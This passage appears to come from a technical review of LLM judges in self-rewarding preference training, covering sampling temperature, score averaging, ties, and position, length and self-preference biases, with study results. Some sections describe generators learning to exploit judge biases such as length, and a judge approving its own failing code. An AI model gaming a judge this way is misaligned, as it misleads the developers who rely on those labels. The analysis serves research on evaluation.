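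The likely reason is rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one scores higher. The judge in this experiment wrote a short explanation before its score, so one changed word early on could alter the rest of the explanation and the score.

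Norman and colleagues found the same kind of variation across many models. Average test-retest reliability at temperature 0 was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of pairs with human preferences, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

### Why a noisier judge can gain more from averaging

Lail and Markham used RewardBench 2, in which each prompt has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham counted it as correct on a prompt only if it gave the correct answer a higher average score than each of the others. They tested GPT-5.4 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 on up to 1,753 prompts.

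With one call per answer, the judge's accuracy was between 71% and 73% at every temperature. Averaging eight calls helped most at temperature 1, the noisiest setting, where accuracy rose by 9.8 points, from 71.7% to 81.5%. At temperature 0, it rose by 4.6 points.

One reason is that averaging reduces random error but not bias. If total error is about the same at both temperatures but more of it is random at temperature 1, averaging eight calls removes more error at that temperature.

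The other reason is that whole-number scores hide small differences. Suppose the judge gives a better answer an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 7 with probability 0.2, and a slightly worse answer an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45. The averages are 7.8 and 7.55, but the most likely score is 8 for both.

| How the pipeline gets the scores | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
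|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One sampled score per answer | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Average of eight sampled scores | 80% | 12% | 8% |

If the judge's most likely score is 8 for both answers, averaging eight sampled scores for each can still show a preference, because the scores vary. At temperature 0, every score would be 8 and the answers would stay tied.

Ties explain much of Lail and Markham's result. At temperature 1, ties fell from 20.4% of prompts with one call to 4.5% with eight. If a tie means a shared top score, a wrong answer won outright on 7.9% of prompts with one call and 14.0% with eight. Of the 15.9-point drop in ties, 9.8 points therefore went to correct answers and 6.1 to wrong ones.

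If every tie earned half a point, the gain would therefore be about two points instead of nearly ten, with accuracy rising from about 82% to 84%. The gain might be somewhat larger with more exact partial credit, since a tie among three answers or among only wrong ones should earn less than half a point. Lail and Markham don't report tie rates at temperature 0, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the 4.6-point and 9.8-point gains comes from ties.

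Averaging judge calls can make labels less accurate in a pipeline that discards ties. Among prompts with a clear winner, the winner was the correct answer 90% of the time with one call and 85% with eight. Averaging gave a winner on a fifth more prompts, but the additional prompts were harder and their labels less reliable. A pipeline that breaks ties at random would benefit more, because averaging replaces some of its random choices with informed ones.

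The first few repeats helped most. Two calls per answer produced more than half of the total gain, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy to 77.3%, and three raised it to 78.4%. Weaker judges gained more from averaging. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the test, improved from 52.3% with one call to 71.4% with eight, which only matched the full model's accuracy with one call.

Variation in the judge's repeated scores was a poor guide to which judgments were wrong. When one prompt that the judge got wrong was compared with one it got right, the scores varied more for the wrong one only about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. A judge can score an answer consistently and still be wrong, and its scores can vary even when they are right on average.

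Judging answers in RewardBench 2 is easier in one respect than judging a model's own candidates, because each prompt has an answer known to be better than the others. Two samples from one generator may be equally good, and averaging the judge's verdicts can then break the tie by turning a slight bias into a definite label.

### Reading the whole distribution

Sampling a score many times is a slow way to estimate its average. If the judge's token probabilities are available, as they are when developers run the model themselves, the pipeline can calculate the average from a single call. Wang and colleagues found that this average was usually more accurate than the most likely verdict.

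Most of the benefit in their tests came from breaking ties, which earned half credit. On RewardBench, an earlier set of human-labelled pairs, using the average instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the right answer on 72% of those. The improvement over half credit on these pairs accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, ties account for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When the most likely scores did not tie, they were about as accurate as the averages.

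A finer scale helped only when the method used the whole score distribution, not just the most likely score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, the most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. Averaging over the distribution and rounding to the nearest whole number reduced ties to 3% and 7%.

Written reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. But judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used average scores. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

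The exception was a direct choice between two answers, where small judges often did worse without the reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, matched human preferences on MT-Bench 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

A judge's score distribution may be narrow after it reasons, yet its scores may still vary between calls. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation at temperature 0 and measured the spread of scores that followed it, which leaves out any variation between explanations. Lail and Markham's judge sampled a new explanation on every call at temperature 1, so averaging its scores also averaged over explanations.

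### Why some studies find that temperature hardly matters

Two studies seem to contradict the idea that a higher temperature makes verdicts less consistent. One of them, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), introduced SAGE, a test of whether judges contradict themselves. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares every pair of six answers in both orders. In the harder version, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes them similar to the candidates in a self-judging pipeline. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

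*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score responses for sycophancy, meaning how far they flattered the user. The judge scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Ten responses were written to be strongly sycophantic, ten to be neutral and ten to be the opposite of sycophantic.

| Study and judge | Measure | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature |
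|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate | 2.8% (at 0) | 13.3% (at 1) |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4.1-mini | Flip rate | 7.9% (at 0) | 13.9% (at 1) |
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, one call | 72.5% (at 0) | 71.7% (at 1) |
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, eight calls | 77.1% (at 0) | 81.5% (at 1) |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Pairs on which order changes the verdict (harder set) | 37.9% (at 0.1) | 37.9% (at 0.9) |
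| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | Pairs on which order changes the verdict (harder set) | 40.5% (at 0.1) | 41.5% (at 0.9) |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Standard deviation of one response's scores | 0.07 (at 0) | 1.01 (at 1) |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Rank correlation of average score with intended level | 0.88 (at 0) | 0.88 (at 1) |

The SAGE measure mostly captures the effect of order. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues had a judge repeat its verdict 20 times on each of 800 pairs, without changing the order. They estimate that a single verdict matched the most common one at least 97% of the time. If a judge had no order bias and a flip rate of 3%, its verdicts would conflict between the two orders on about 6% of pairs, far below the 38% or more in the harder set. The low flip rate also suggests that varying the order may have contributed to Yagubyan's 14%, although the judges and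 answers were different.

Random flips would still affect the SAGE measure, creating conflicts on pairs where the judge would otherwise be consistent and removing some on pairs where order decides the verdict. If the share of conflicts started at 38%, an added flip rate of 14%, spread evenly over all pairs, would raise it by about six points. Qwen3-4B's share stayed within a tenth of a point across five temperatures, so sampling probably added little noise to its verdicts. This agrees with Yang, Hou and Yang's earlier finding that repeated votes from Qwen3 judges at temperature 0.7 contained nearly the same errors.

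Qwen 3 was less consistent in *Rating Roulette* (2025) than in SAGE. It gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases, though it was the most consistent of the three judges tested. At least one of the three judgments differed in the other cases, which implies an average flip rate of at least 13%. The task, model version or amount of written reasoning could explain the difference.

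The SAGE figures are also averages over 9,750 pairs, and an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 samples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not models next to each other in the ranking. A preference pair gets its label from individual verdicts, so it doesn't benefit from averaging over hundreds of other samples.

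Bohacek and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same response from 0.07 to 1.01. The ranking hardly changed because the three groups of responses were far apart and because the researchers averaged five scores per response, which would reduce independent noise from about 1 point to 0.45. Their correlation also doesn't measure whether the judge can rank two responses within the same group. Two candidates that one model writes for one prompt are usually more like responses from the same group, so noise could reverse many of their labels without changing this correlation.

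## When the judge errs in a consistent direction

A judge that gives the same verdict on every call may still be responding to something other than quality. The small judge in the RLCD experiments did this, and a preference model trained on its labels disagreed with people more often than chance. Consistent errors matter most when two answers are close in quality, because even a slight bias then decides the label.

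Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built a large set of such close pairs. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside judges scored every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared equal answers by other models, in both orders, at temperature 0.

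The paper reports how often a designated answer won in both orders. Each answer in a pair is designated in turn, so doubling that figure gives the share of pairs in which the same answer won in both orders. This share was at least two-thirds for 13 of the 20 models. It was 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16% for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the larger models therefore had firm preferences between answers of supposedly equal quality, while the smallest ones mostly chose based on the order of the answers. Some of the firm preferences may reflect real differences in quality that the scores missed, since the two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

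### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge adds 0.2 points to whichever answer comes first and makes no other errors, swapping the order changes the winner on every pair with a quality gap below 0.2. When quality among answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.6, the swap changes the winner on 19% of pairs. When the standard deviation is 0.2, it changes the winner on 52%, because more of the gaps are smaller than the bonus.

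Random error can also reverse a verdict when the order changes. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ on each call, the two orders give different winners with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this limit as a test in *Who Judges Matters*. Across judges from four families of open models, verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs, so random error can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time.

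How often a judge reverses its choice when two answers swap places varies widely with the judge and with whether it may declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that, when judges had to pick the better summary, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its choice on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and allowed ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same position in both orders in 3.3% of its decisions and Claude Sonnet 4 in 5.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A small model that judges its own answers and has to choose one is therefore at particular risk of such reversals.

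Judges with a position bias usually favor the first answer, though GPT-5 leaned slightly toward the second. Even related models differ. Of the 29 close pairs that Yagubyan tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. Showing more answers at once makes the problem worse. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that most judges kept their choice less than half the time when the order of three or four answers changed.

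If a pipeline lists two samples from one model in arbitrary order, a label decided by the order is right half the time. Position bias therefore makes labels less accurate, but it doesn't favor any type of answer, so the generator can't learn to exploit it. In the example with the 0.2-point bonus, judging each pair once would give 91% correct labels with the wide spread in quality and 74% with the narrow one. Judging the pairs again in the same order would reproduce every wrong label.

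### Length

Length is a property of the answer, so a generator can learn to write longer answers if the judge favors them. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when a human annotator called two answers equal but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Averages by language ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If a DPO dataset consisted only of such pairs, the average update at the start of training would favor longer answers about 37% as strongly as if the longer answer always won.

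This figure doesn't isolate length, because a longer answer may also say more. People also favored longer answers, in 60.2% of all comparisons, compared with 64.9% for the judges. On overall quality, the judges favored the longer answer 9.1 points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long as the other, but slightly less often than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%. The two answers in each pair came from different models. Two samples from one model are probably closer in length, so length would probably decide fewer of their labels.

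However, judges also prefer longer answers when comparing answers by the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, they found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Here too, the longer answers may have been more complete. An early test by Zheng and colleagues separated length from completeness more cleanly by padding answers with repetitive lists. Judges that correctly called two identical answers a tie still preferred the padded answers.

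An outside judge can have the same weakness. This may be why replacing the self-judge with Auto-J in the temporal self-rewarding experiment raised the raw win rate but not the length-corrected one.

### Why a general liking for its own work cancels out

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers over equally good ones from other sources. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in 2023 but had too little data to tell whether it existed. A year later, *Justice or Prejudice?* advised against using the same model to generate and judge answers.

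That advice makes sense when a model's answers compete with those of other models. In the self-judging setup, both candidates come from the judge's own model. Split the bias $b$ into a bonus $u$, which the judge gives to everything it wrote, and a part $v$ that varies from answer to answer. For two answers by the same model,

$$b_1 - b_2 = (u + v_1) - (u + v_2) = v_1 - v_2$$

The bonus cancels. A judge could overrate all its own answers by two points and still label every pair correctly.

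*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured a bonus of this kind. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. Describing a set as the judge's "own selection" instead of another model's raised its average score by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion, whether or not the judge had chosen it. In a self-judged pair, both answers would carry the same description and get the same bonus.

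When the same model wrote both answers and judges them, self-preference can mislabel the pair only if it depends on something that differs between the answers. The leading candidate is the probability the judge assigns to each answer's text.

### Do judges prefer familiar text?

Researchers usually measure familiarity with perplexity. For an answer of $n$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives token $t$ after the text before it,

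$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens was one half. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity because it sampled them from its own probabilities.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that a judge favors its own output because that text has low perplexity, meaning the model finds it predictable. They tested eight models and found a particularly strong self-preference in GPT-4. Compared with human evaluators, the judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it.

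Awuni and colleagues tested the idea across model families. No judge scored its own text, but each gave answers from its own family 6.7 percentage points more support on average. Those answers were also more familiar to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and style, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Adding each answer's likelihood to the regression lowered that figure to about 53%, a 61% drop in the effect on the log-odds scale.

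The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Predictable text may also be better in ways the controls missed, and the likelihoods covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng reworded the answers being judged. Replacing a few words with synonyms weakened self-preference, and paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse it. Mahbub and Feng think that judges recognize their own style. But rewording also changes how probable a text is, so the judges may instead prefer text they find more probable.

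Other results suggest that familiarity explains only part of a judge's preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs, so recognition may also contribute.

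None of these studies had a judge compare two of its own answers, which are likely to be much closer in familiarity than answers from different families. In the earlier example, a model chooses every token from three options with scores 2, 1 and 0. If it writes two 200-token answers at temperature 1, their average log-probabilities per token typically differ by about 0.07. The difference between the families tested by Awuni and colleagues was 0.69, about ten times as large. Real answers from the same model could differ by more than 0.07, because an unusual opening can make the rest of an answer unusual too. Short answers also differ more, because the average covers fewer tokens. In the example, the typical difference between five-token answers is about 0.4.

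If two answers are equally good and the judge adds little random error, the more familiar one will win nearly every time, even if it is only slightly more familiar. Over many pairs, this would train the generator to give its most typical answers even more often.

### Why studies disagree about self-preference

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges favor their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that 8 of 20 models favored their own answers, 9 favored other models' answers and 3 showed almost no bias. All eight judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues favored their own answers. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when judges only had to check objective requirements, while Chae and colleagues found none after applying statistical controls. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies separate self-preference from a justified preference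 for better answers.

| Study | How it controls for quality | Result | What could still look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Uses pairs that two outside judges scored as equal | 8 models positive, 9 negative, 3 near zero | A style that most judges like |
| Ansari and colleagues | Compares how the author and seven other judges rank the same answer | All 8 positive, by 1.22 places on average | A model that writes what it sincerely values |
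| Pombal and colleagues | Uses programs to check each requirement | 8 of 12 judges clearly positive on coding, 2 of 12 on following instructions | Errors that the author finds hard to see |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Subtracts the preferences of people and unrelated judges | 9 of 12 combinations of judge and related generator positive, by 5 to 11 points | Tastes shared within a model family |
| Chae and colleagues | Adjusts for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge | No positive effect among the 8 judges that used the scale properly | Little, but the models wrote no text |

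Yang, Hu and colleagues matched answers on quality, but not on general appeal. From the rate at which each model chose its own answer in both orders, they subtracted a baseline: half the share of pairs from other models in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. This corrects for judges that follow the order, but it doesn't remove preferences for length and style, although they say it does. A model whose answers appeal to most judges will therefore seem to favor itself, and a model with less appealing answers will seem to favor others. The near-zero result for Llama 3.2 3B doesn't show that it judges fairly either, because it chose the same answer in both orders in only about 1% of pairs.

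Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's treatment of different candidates can be misleading. By that measure, Qwen 2.5 seemed to favor its own family by 16.0 points and Yi 1.5 seemed unbiased, at −0.4. These estimates mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When the team instead compared how different judges treated the same candidate, both families had a bias of 7.6 points. Matching on quality, as Yang, Hu and colleagues did, should remove much of this problem but leaves differences in style.

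Ansari and colleagues also compared how different judges ranked the same answer, so general appeal can't explain their result. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 places, so the names didn't cause the bias. But a model that favors thorough sourcing will both write well-sourced answers and rank them highly, and those rankings may be correct. A review by doctors could help settle this, but it was incomplete.

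The result also depended on whether the judges ranked or scored the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones.

The null result from Chae and colleagues is compatible with familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Every set in their experiment used the same prewritten sentences, so no model could prefer its own wording. The models did have recognizable habits of selection, and a simple classifier identified which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But once the team adjusted for quality, judges didn't reward choices that resembled their own. If self-preference is real in ordinary text, it may come more from the wording than from the choice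 of content.

When a model trains on pairs it wrote itself, the cause of the judge's bias matters more than its average size. A judge that greatly overrates everything it writes can still label these pairs well, because the bias raises both answers equally. Even without an average preference for its own writing, a judge can favor the longer or more familiar answer.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may also miss an error for the same reason the generator made it. If the generator misunderstands a question, a judge with the same weights may misunderstand it too and find no error in the answer.

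Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that much apparent self-preference comes from difficulty judging hard questions. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how strongly it preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judges had simply been favoring themselves, this preference should have disappeared. Across 37,448 pairs, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained.

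On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B assigned an average probability of 62% to its own wrong answers beating a correct one. The average for other models' wrong answers was 43%, so it had trouble identifying the correct answer and also favored its own. On a set of competition math problems, the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B averaged 48% for its own wrong answers and 50% for those of other models, which is close to guessing.

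The team also reran the comparisons from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had used three outside models to decide which answer was better. On general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference fell from 39 points to 7 and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 44 to 23, so the control doesn't account for every case.

When both answers in a pair come from one model and the aim is to teach correctness, the useful pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one, so they come from questions the model sometimes fails. Roytburg and colleagues show that judges are unreliable on questions they answered wrongly themselves. A near-even average could come from either random verdicts or confident mistakes in both directions. The team found that judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures of uncertainty.

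A blind spot may also explain part of the most extreme result from Pombal and colleagues, in which GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 could have misread a problem when writing the code, then missed the failure because it misread the problem the same way when judging. The ratio is also large partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. It rarely approved other models' failures, so approving even a modest number of its own would produce a large ratio. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for how hard each problem is, so blind spots are unlikely to account for all of it.

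Zhou tested a model on its own answers, and it accepted nearly all the correct ones but also most of the wrong ones. If its verdicts on two answers are independent, it would give different verdicts in only 36% of right-wrong pairs, but it would favor the right answer in 93% of those. In that experiment, accepting wrong answers would therefore leave many more pairs unlabeled than mislabeled. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a model confused by a question may reject the correct answer and accept the usual mistake.

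Different models can share blind spots. Kohli's nine judges, for example, counted for only about as much as two independent votes. Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar overlap in preference judgments, where their five best judges agreed with one another more than with the human annotators. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 among the judges and 0.28 between the judges and the annotators. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In more than half of these cases, the judges all preferred the same response and the annotator called a tie. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so some of the apparent errors may be the annotator's.

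Choosing a judge from another family may not help much with this. In the same data, judges from the same family agreed about as often (0.30) as judges from different families (0.29). Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that judges favor models that behave like them, whether or not they are related. An outside judge removes the bonus a model gives all its own work, but that bonus already cancels out when one model writes both answers.

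## Whether sharing the settings is itself the cause

Judges can favor long answers or miss familiar errors at any temperature, and whichever model wrote the answers, so those failures don't depend on shared settings. But there is also an argument that sharing the settings is enough to lose the signal. It has four premises:

1. Both candidates come from one distribution.
2. The quality gap between them is therefore small.
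3. A judge at the same temperature is noisy enough to hide a gap of that size.
4. No single temperature suits both roles.

If all four were true, no shared temperature would produce good labels, and developers would have to separate the two roles.

### Two answers from one distribution

The first premise is true by definition, so neither answer is more likely to be better before they are judged. RLCD's contrasting prompts and the temporal method's older rejected answers avoid this by making one answer likely to be better from the start.

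But chance alone can produce large differences in quality. A model that solves a math problem half the time gives one right and one wrong answer in half of its pairs.

Training on the model's own answers also helps because the pairs contain mistakes the model actually makes. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on pairs from several sources, all labeled by the same reward model. Gemma's own pairs led to a length-corrected win rate of 68.4%. Pairs written entirely by larger models led to 65.9% (Llama 3.3 70B), 65.8% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 57.2% (Athene-70B). A Mistral model with little post-training instead learned more from Qwen's answers than from its own.

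Taking the two answers from different sources doesn't guarantee a better result either. In their temporal self-rewarding experiments, Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that took the chosen answer from an existing dataset and the rejected one from the model's own lowest-scoring answers. Four rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 6.0% to 7.2%, while ordinary self-rewarding raised it to 19.7%. The dataset's answers may have been no better than the model's best, which would explain the poor result.

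### How small the gaps are

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which describes a self-rewarding method that also trains the judge, provides some evidence that the quality gaps between a model's answers are small. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Usually no more than 50 of the 35,000 answers were exact duplicates, but answers to the same prompt often received tied scores. The team attributes the ties to "minimal quality differences between responses", although the five-point scale may also have been too coarse.

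*AIPO* (2024) reports that repeated rounds of DPO on a model's own answers made the model's writing longer and less informative, and hypothesizes that DPO was vulnerable to this because the answers were similar to one another. Labels that favored longer answers could have had the same effect.

However, answers that look alike can be good training material. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on pairs in which the chosen answer was correct. They tried four kinds of rejected answer: a reply to an unrelated question, a reply to a related question, a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at a lower one. The model improved most with the last kind, which they consider the hardest to distinguish from a correct answer. The two answers in each pair still differed in correctness, and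 the labels were reliable, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn from pairs with almost no quality gap.

Jin and colleagues also varied the generator's temperature on general chat prompts, using a separate reward model as the judge. Lowering the temperature toward 1 improved the trained model, but much lower settings made the answers less varied and the trained model worse.

### Equal temperature, unequal randomness

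There is good evidence that a higher temperature can make a judge noisier. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If every pair were equally unstable, a 70% repeat rate would mean that each verdict had about an 18% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict on that pair.

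The same temperature doesn't produce the same amount of randomness in both roles, because a verdict and an essay come from very different distributions. Suppose that at each step the model chooses between two tokens, and the likelier one has a logit 3 higher. At temperature 0.8, the model picks the less likely token 2.3% of the time. A judge that gives its verdict in one such token has a flip rate of 2.3%, while a generator that makes 300 such choices in a row has only about a one-in-a-million chance of writing the same essay twice.

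This contrast is weaker when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, because the explanation is also a long sample. How much the verdict then varies seems to depend on the judge and the pairs, since Feng and colleagues found a flip rate of at most 3% and Yagubyan found rates of about 14%.

One can also remove the judge's noise without changing the temperature. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is the log-probability the model assigns it. The model doesn't sample a verdict, so the same two answers always get the same label. Training then increases the probability of likely answers relative to unlikely ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and training reaches its target exactly, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one.

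This has the same effect as halving the temperature, if temperature applied to whole answers instead of tokens. The labels contain no random error, but they only record which answers the model already found more likely. They help if likelier answers tend to be better, and otherwise they reflect only the familiarity bias described earlier.

### One temperature for two jobs

The case for separate temperatures is that generated answers should vary while verdicts should be consistent. *LLM4Trust* recommends a temperature of 0 for evaluation because it makes outputs more consistent. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at 0.7 but verdicts at 0.1.

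However, as Lail and Markham found, randomness can help a judge if the pipeline averages its scores. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), two models scored answers to a varied set of tasks. The average of five sampled scores correlated better with human ratings than the single score from greedy decoding.

| Judge | Greedy score | Majority of five | Average of five | Average of five, without criteria or reference answer |
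|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.346 |

The average can fall between two whole scores, which may be why it did better than the majority vote. The comparison slightly favors the sampled judge, which got five calls while the greedy judge got one, but repeating a greedy judgment would add little. The correlations also cover many different prompts, so they don't show how well either method separates two similar answers.

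The judging prompt mattered much more than the sampling method. Removing the scoring criteria and the reference answer from the prompt lowered the correlation by 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Llama. Before any self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues' model ranked pairs of human-written answers correctly 65.1% of the time with their own judging prompt and 26.6% with an alternative. The second figure is so far below 50% probably because ties counted as errors.

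The generator may not need an exact temperature. Gemma's win rates in the *InCo-DPO* experiments stayed within two points between 0.5 and 0.8. *BARE* (2025), which studies synthetic training data instead of preference pairs, tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the temperature generally produced small gains compared with its own method, which adds a base model to generate the data. A shared temperature between 0.7 and 1 may therefore suit both roles reasonably well, especially if the pipeline averages several judgments.

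### Systems that shared the settings and improved

Several experiments used the same sampling settings for the generator and the judge. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, before and after training. The win rates are length-corrected, except those from Yuan and colleagues.

| Experiment | Model | Temperature, top-p | Candidates | Judgments per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
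| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 0.7, 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 9.9% → 20.4% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, full method | Llama 3 8B | 0.8, 0.95 | 7 | 11 | 22.9% → 39.4% |
| The same, without judge training | Llama 3 8B | 0.8, 0.95 | 7 | 11 | 22.9% → 35.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary self-rewarding | Llama 3.2 3B | 1, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 3.0% → 3.4% |
| The same | Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 8.7% → 19.9% |
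| The same | Llama 3.1 70B | 1, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 20.0% → 35.6% |
| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 11.5% → 21.5% |
| The same | Mistral-7B | 1, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | 12.7% → 25.5% |

Yuan and colleagues first used human-written examples to teach their model to follow instructions and judge answers. They then ran two rounds of DPO, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. They averaged three judgments per answer because the scores varied, and discarded pairs with equal scores.

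Some of the improvement may be due to length, since the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human evaluators also preferred the later versions, but the evaluators were the researchers themselves, and people tend to like longer answers too. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school math and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest their training prompts may not have been relevant to these skills. Another possible explanation is that the judge didn't reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones.

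Length doesn't explain the Meta-Rewarding result. When scores were close, the pipeline chose the shortest of the top answers and rejected the longest of the bottom ones, which kept the average answer near 2,000 characters. About 2.5 points of the improvement came from an initial round of training on judging examples, before the model trained on any of its own pairs.

In Meta-Rewarding, the model also acts as a "meta-judge", which compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The model then trains on these pairs of judgments as well as on the usual pairs of answers. For each prompt, the team selected the answer whose scores varied most. The method depends on some randomness in the judge, because otherwise its judgments of an answer would be identical and the meta-judge would have nothing to compare.

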